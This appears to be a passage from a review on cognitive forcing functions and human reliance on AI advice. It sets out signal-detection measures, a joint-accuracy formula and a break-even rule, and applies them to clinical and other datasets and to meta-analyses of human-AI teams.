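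Benk and Miller tested this idea with 290 people, who judged whether a given theme was present among 16 words. The researchers selected the AI's outputs from the language model GPT-4 so that it was right 70% of the time. One group had no AI, three saw a recommendation in some form, and one could explore the evidence without a recommendation.

Here, c is the evidence threshold for the task, so a lower value means people needed less evidence to say the theme was present.

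| Design | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with exploration of alternatives | −0.21 |
| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Of the four designs, only the three with a recommendation significantly lowered the threshold. Neither task sensitivity (d′) nor accuracy differed significantly between the designs. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation spent 48.5 seconds on each decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation, but the extra time brought no detectable overall gain.

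Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a hidden bias. They add that people who knew more about the task were better at it but just as prone to the shift. The contrast between designs is less certain than the pattern of significant results suggests, because the estimates for a plain recommendation and for exploration alone differ by only 0.10, and each has a standard error of 0.06. The contrast is much clearer for recommendations with explanations.

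The main limitation of these measures as evidence about cognitive forcing is that they concern the task, not the advice, so they can't show whether any group accepted right recommendations more often than wrong ones.

A lower task threshold also doesn't prove that people's standard of evidence changed. Suppose people have a c of 1.16 and a d′ of 1 without AI, then copy the AI's answer on a random tenth of the puzzles. If the AI is right about 70% of puzzles with the theme and 70% of those without it, their c falls to 0.99 and their d′ to 0.92. That is close to the shift with a plain recommendation, although they judge the other nine tenths of the puzzles exactly as before. To find out what happened, researchers could check how often people's answers match the AI's recommendations, separately for right and wrong recommendations. The group without a recommendation had no advice to accept or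 reject, so discrimination between right and wrong advice has no meaning for that group.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) separates the questions a model got right from those it got wrong. Of 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, it got 46 right and 76 wrong. Showing people the model's two most likely answers clearly raised their accuracy on the questions it got right, but brought no meaningful gain on those it got wrong. The results did not show this imbalance when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. This suggests a way to use people's thinking before a recommendation can influence it, though it replaces the task of judging advice instead of helping people do it better.

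### Conditions for better discrimination

These findings suggest that a forcing function is most likely to improve discrimination under the following conditions. These predictions are all inferences, because none of the experiments described here has varied the conditions together with a forcing function.

- The advice is much easier to check than the problem is to solve. The maze studies support this for explanations.
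- The forcing step directs people to that check. A general request to reflect may only make them warier.
- Users know enough to recognise a fault when they see one, and to recognise a sound answer as well.
- People have information that the AI lacks, or tend to make different mistakes. This matters most when they can't verify the answer and have only their own judgment to compare it with.
- The interface makes it as easy to adopt the AI's answer after a check as to reject it.

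## Effects on the accuracy of the final decision

A forcing function can make people better at telling right advice from wrong and still make their final decisions less accurate. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the person and the AI disagree, and how often each is right when they do.

### A formula for joint accuracy

Berger and colleagues give a formula for tasks with two possible answers, in which a person forms a judgment, sees the AI's answer and then decides. The person alone would be right in a share pH of cases, and the AI is right in a share pAI. H and F are again the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, but here only for advice that contradicts the person's first judgment.

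joint accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − F) + (1 − pH)pAI·H

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right, the second covers cases where only the person is right and rejects the advice, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right and the person accepts its advice. Cases where both are wrong add nothing, because with only two possible answers they have chosen the same wrong one.

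Suppose that a person is right in 70% of 1,000 cases and the AI in 80%, with both right in 560, only the person in 140, only the AI in 240, and neither in 60. If, when the AI disagrees with her, she accepts its advice 70% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong, she makes 560 + 70 + 168 = 798 correct decisions.

The formula multiplies pH by pAI because it assumes that the person's errors and the AI's errors are independent, meaning that the person is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the AI is. This is rarely quite true, because people and AI often make the same errors. The formula also assumes that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with. Even so, it correctly predicted whether AI advice or a rival procedure would be more accurate in 37 of the 41 comparisons that Berger and colleagues made.

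### The break-even rule

Suppose that a forcing function lowers both F and H. The fall in F adds correct decisions where only the person was right, and the fall in H removes them where only the AI was right. Joint accuracy rises if the gain is larger than the loss:

pH(1 − pAI) × fall in F > (1 − pH)pAI × fall in H

Rearranged, this gives the break-even rule:

fall in F / fall in H > (1 − pH)pAI / [pH(1 − pAI)]

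The right-hand side is the ratio of disagreements in which the AI is right to those in which the person is right. Researchers who have counted the disagreements can use that ratio without assuming independence. If H doesn't fall, any fall in F improves accuracy.

| Person's accuracy alone | AI right 60% | AI right 80% | AI right 90% | AI right 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 12.7 |
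| 70% | 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

In the example with 1,000 cases, suppose that a prompt cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 30% and acceptance of right advice from 70% to 60%. The first fall is twice the second, which is above the break-even ratio of 1.7. The prompt prevents 28 errors and causes 24, a net gain of four correct decisions. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the break-even ratio would be 8.1, and the same prompt would prevent 7 errors and cause between 28 and 29. Yet d′, which measures how well people discriminate between right and wrong advice, rises from 0.52 to 0.78 in both cases. In the meal experiment, too, discrimination seems to have improved without a net gain in accuracy.

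A forcing function can also raise people's own accuracy (pH), as predicting first did for Green and Chen's participants. This can improve joint accuracy even if people use the advice in the same way. For example, if the AI is right 80% of the time and people accept 34% of correct advice and 20% of incorrect advice when it contradicts them, raising pH from 70% to 75% lifts joint accuracy from 75.4% to 78.8%.

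### When lowering reliance is enough

If people accept advice without regard to its quality, following the AI less lowers F and H by the same amount, so accuracy rises only if the AI is less accurate than the person. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time, her AI is right 60% of the time, and she accepts 60% of its contradicting advice at random. Her final decisions will be right 68% of the time. A forcing function that halved her acceptance rate would raise this to 74% without making her any better at judging the advice, but hiding the AI would raise it to 80%. When people can't tell good advice from bad at all, a forcing function that improves accuracy by lowering reliance therefore helps less than removing the AI.

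Raising the acceptance threshold, which discards the least convincing advice first, can help even when the AI is better than the person, provided that the person was accepting nearly all of its advice. With a d′ of 1, someone who accepts 98% of right contradicting advice also accepts 85% of wrong contradicting advice. If she becomes strict enough to accept only 93% of the right advice, she accepts 68% of the wrong. Her acceptance of wrong advice falls by 17 percentage points and her acceptance of right advice by 5, a ratio of 3.4. If she is right 70% of the time on her own, this makes her final decisions more accurate with an AI that is right 80% of the time, but less accurate with one that is right 95% of the time.

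A change in accuracy doesn't show how an interface produced it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) shows that two interventions can look equally effective even if one increases reliance on the AI and the other reduces it.

The reliance level alone is also a poor guide to accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and people who follow two thirds of its recommendations. Their accuracy can be anywhere from one third, if they override only correct recommendations, to 100%, if they override only mistakes. The range narrows as people follow the AI more. If they follow 90% of its recommendations, accuracy is between 56.7% and 76.7%, since overriding a tenth of them can't change accuracy by more than ten points. The paper gives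 a wider range, from 43.3% to 77.7%, which seems to be an arithmetic error.

### When some errors cost more than others

The rule so far weights all errors equally. If some errors do more harm than others, the break-even ratio becomes the original ratio times the harm of rejecting right advice, divided by the harm of accepting wrong advice. If accepting wrong advice is five times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the ratio of 1.7 falls to about 0.3 and the ratio of 8.1 to 1.6. A forcing function that lowers overall accuracy could then still be worth using.

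In practice, though, the harm from an error usually depends on what the error is, not on whether the AI suggested it. Suppose that for a border officer, letting an impostor through is ten times as bad as delaying an honest traveller. An impostor gets through if the officer accepts a wrong "match" or rejects a right "no match". If the basic ratio is 1.7 for both kinds of advice, weighting by harm changes it to 0.17 for "match" and 17 for "no match". So the officer should be warier of the AI when it answers "match" and more willing to trust it when it answers "no match". A forcing step that makes her warier of both answers would stop some impostors but let others through.

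Cognitive forcing can also take time. The prompt in the example led to four more correct decisions per 1,000 cases. A 30-second wait with the same benefit would add more than eight hours over 1,000 cases, or about two hours for each extra correct decision.

### How people respond to contradicting advice

Whether forcing is likely to improve accuracy depends on the mistakes people make without it. Berger and colleagues assembled ten datasets with 41,809 choices by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Two datasets covered skin cancer, and two covered growths found during colonoscopy, one with expert doctors and one with less experienced ones. In the other six, people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, whether hotel reviews were genuine, whether videos were deepfakes, whether headlines were true, and whether offenders would be arrested again. The AI was right 77% of the time overall,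 ranging from 52% on headlines to 87% on hotel reviews.

The AI contradicted the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and people adopted its answer in 34% of those. It contradicted them and was wrong in 13% of cases, and people kept their own answer in 80% of those. With H = 0.34 and F = 0.20:

d′ = z(0.34) − z(0.20) = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43

c = −½(−0.41 − 0.84) = 0.63

People were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to accept either. The break-even ratio is 21/13, or about 1.6.

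| Per 100 cases | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI contradicts the person and is right (21) | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| AI contradicts the person and is wrong (13) | 2.6 | 10.4 |

People lost about five times as many correct decisions by rejecting right advice as by accepting wrong advice. A forcing function that stopped people from accepting any wrong advice in these disagreements would make at most 2.6 more decisions in 100 correct. That gain would disappear if acceptance of right advice fell from 34% to 22%.

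A forcing function that only raised the threshold for accepting advice would do worse. With d′ fixed at 0.43, halving acceptance of wrong advice to 10% would lower acceptance of right advice to about 20%. In every 100 decisions, this would prevent 1.3 errors but cause 3.0. The best threshold for this d′ and these disagreements is a c of about −1.1. People would then accept 91% of right advice and 82% of wrong advice, and make about four more correct decisions in 100. Accepting the AI's answer every time it contradicted them would have gained them 3.5.

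These averages combine very different tasks. On hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, which gives a break-even ratio of 6.4. On book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, which gives a ratio of 0.7. People judging book reviews could therefore become more accurate by following the AI less, even if they got no better at telling its good advice from bad.

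### Where the first judgments came from

Berger and colleagues observed people's first judgments directly in six of the ten datasets. In three of those six, on rearrest, deepfakes and skin cancer, people answered, saw the advice and could then revise their answer. In the other three, doctors judged all the cases alone and later judged them again with AI. In the colonoscopy dataset, the two rounds were at least two weeks apart, so some doctors may have changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the advice.

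In the remaining four datasets, different people worked with and without AI, so Berger and colleagues inferred acceptance by comparing the two groups. For each case, they measured acceptance as the percentage by which disagreement with the AI was lower among people with advice than among unaided people. They set acceptance to zero if no unaided person disagreed with the AI or if people with advice disagreed more often than unaided people. The first rule lowers the average and the second raises it, so the overall direction of any error is unclear.

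The 80% for rejecting wrong advice may also be too high because the analysis counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, and the AI in the headline study was unsure about 65% of the true headlines. Someone who correctly believed one of those headlines could therefore count as having rejected wrong advice, even though the AI had given no verdict.

This analysis did not test cognitive forcing. In several of the datasets, people answered before seeing the advice, which may have made them more reluctant to change their minds, but the analysis did not compare them with people who saw the advice at once. The rearrest study included such a group, but Berger and colleagues left it out. The data show how much accuracy a forcing function could gain or lose with people who behave like this, but not what effect it would have on them.

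### Clinicians who had already judged the case

Campagner and colleagues publish counts from seven clinical datasets in which clinicians always gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The colorectal data come from the same study as Berger and colleagues' two colonoscopy datasets, but the other data add new evidence. The acceptance rates and ratios below are calculated from these counts.

| Diagnosis | Right contradicting advice accepted | Wrong contradicting advice accepted | Break-even ratio | Errors from rejecting right advice | Errors from accepting wrong advice |
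|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries (MRI) | 16% | 9% | 1.3 | 238 | 21 |
| Heart rhythm (ECG) | 41% | 14% | 2.1 | 102 | 12 |
| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 81% | 10% | 0.9 | 9 | 5 |
| Risk of bleeding (endoscopy) | 37% | 15% | 2.1 | 649 | 75 |
| Inflamed bowel (endoscopy) | 34% | 15% | 1.3 | 350 | 61 |
| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 34% | 22% | 0.8 | 345 | 141 |
| Colorectal growths (endoscopy) | 77% | 36% | 0.7 | 251 | 540 |

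In six of the seven datasets, rejecting right advice caused more errors than accepting wrong advice, often at least five times as many. Accepting wrong advice caused more errors only in the colorectal data.

The formula assumes that people keep an answer the AI agrees with. According to the counts, clinicians changed such an answer in at most 1.5% of decisions in five of the datasets, in 4% of the colorectal decisions and in 9% of the decisions on spinal X-rays. The assumption is therefore a reasonable approximation for most of these tasks, but a poor one for the spinal X-rays.

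Clinicians with AI were more accurate than either the AI alone or clinicians alone in three datasets: spinal fractures, colitis and colorectal growths. In the other four, the AI alone was more accurate than clinicians, with or without its advice. Clinicians with AI fell short in those four because they rejected between 59% and 84% of the right advice. Campagner and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts fit this explanation less well, because clinicians also rejected about 85% to 91% of the wrong advice that contradicted them.

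Campagner and colleagues also recommend interfaces that slow people down, for instance by having them make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice, to protect their skills. That may be a good reason to use such interfaces. But these clinicians had all judged first, and in most of the datasets their most common error was already rejecting good advice. In those datasets, a further step that made them warier would have added to that error.

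### Letting a second person settle disagreements

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which people don't have to judge the AI's advice. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, judges the case independently, and that judgment is final.

They simulated this by recombining answers that people had given without AI. Across the ten datasets, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than AI advice (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), with gains between 0.2 and 6.6 points in individual datasets. It was also more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. Those three all used the hotel reviews, where people's accuracy was close to chance and a second person was little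 help.

The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right and rejected its answer in 47% of those where it was wrong. If we count siding with the AI as accepting its advice, these rates give a d′ of 0.48 and a c of −0.31, compared with 0.43 and 0.63 for people who saw the advice. The second person was therefore only slightly better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Accuracy rose because the AI's answer prevailed more often and was usually right.

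When the AI was wrong, however, the confirmation tree was 11.9 points less accurate than AI advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people working alone. An organisation that keeps a human in the process mainly to catch the AI's mistakes might reasonably prefer a procedure that is less accurate overall.

The tree also takes more labour, because it needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and in about 34% on average. With an accuracy gain of 4.45 percentage points, that is roughly eight second opinions for each additional correct decision. Berger and colleagues suggest keeping the most skilled people for this role, since they would see only the contested cases. The procedure did worse than AI advice when the second person came from the least accurate third.

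In the pooled data, 34 of every 100 cases involve a disagreement, and 21 of those are resolved correctly with a second person. Accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement would also resolve 21 correctly, without a second person. This comparison doesn't show that the second person is useless, because it combines datasets in which the AI was better than people with others in which it was worse. But the tree should have to outperform both the AI alone and people with AI advice before anyone pays for it. Legal and ethical requirements for human approval may still rule out using the AI alone.

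### How people and AI compare across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar shortfall beyond these datasets. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

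When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination was more accurate than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on both. With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 69% on fake hotel reviews and from 81% to 90% on images of birds. The break-even ratio is 2.2 for the hotel reviews and 0.6 for the birds.

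Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That may be true, but much of the pattern could arise without any such difference. For example, people might always accept 34% of correct advice that contradicts them and 20% of incorrect advice that does. If they are right 80% of the time and the AI 70%, their joint accuracy is 80%, the same as if they worked alone. If the AI is right 80% of the time and they are right 70%, the same reluctance to accept advice gives a joint accuracy of 75%, almost five points below the AI alone.

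Reducing reliance on AI advice has the best chance of improving decisions when people are more accurate than the AI, and human-AI combinations already do well in those settings. When the AI is more accurate, people working with it do worse than the AI alone, and cognitive forcing will widen this gap unless it makes people substantially better at telling good advice from bad.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers newer evidence on generative AI, again found that people with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Its AI agents search for experiments, read them and extract the results, and the system updates itself as new papers appear. These figures come from the October 2026 run, which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in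 the earlier analysis. Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, measured the AI alone and so could be used for the second comparison. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to −0.20. Humans checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so extraction errors could have affected the figures.

Both analyses compare people working with AI against either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever scored higher in each experiment. When those two scores are close, the higher one is partly luck, which makes the combination look somewhat worse than it is. This is unlikely to explain the combination's large shortfall in experiments where the AI was clearly better than the people. Neither analysis reports a separate estimate for cognitive forcing.

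Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, dispute the pessimistic reading of the 2024 results. They reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only ten included a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. A typical participant saw 30 cases in one session without practice or feedback, and so had little chance to discover when the AI was reliable.

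| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better party (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The contrast is largest for explanations, which fits the idea that people need a way to learn whether an explanation is a sign of good advice. But only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and no experiment varied only the feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways.

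The reanalysis also included three studies with data on each decision. Participants gradually came to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when the task offered signals they could learn from. For people as reluctant to follow AI advice as those in the ten datasets, this learning would raise accuracy by increasing reliance, whereas most forcing functions reduce reliance.
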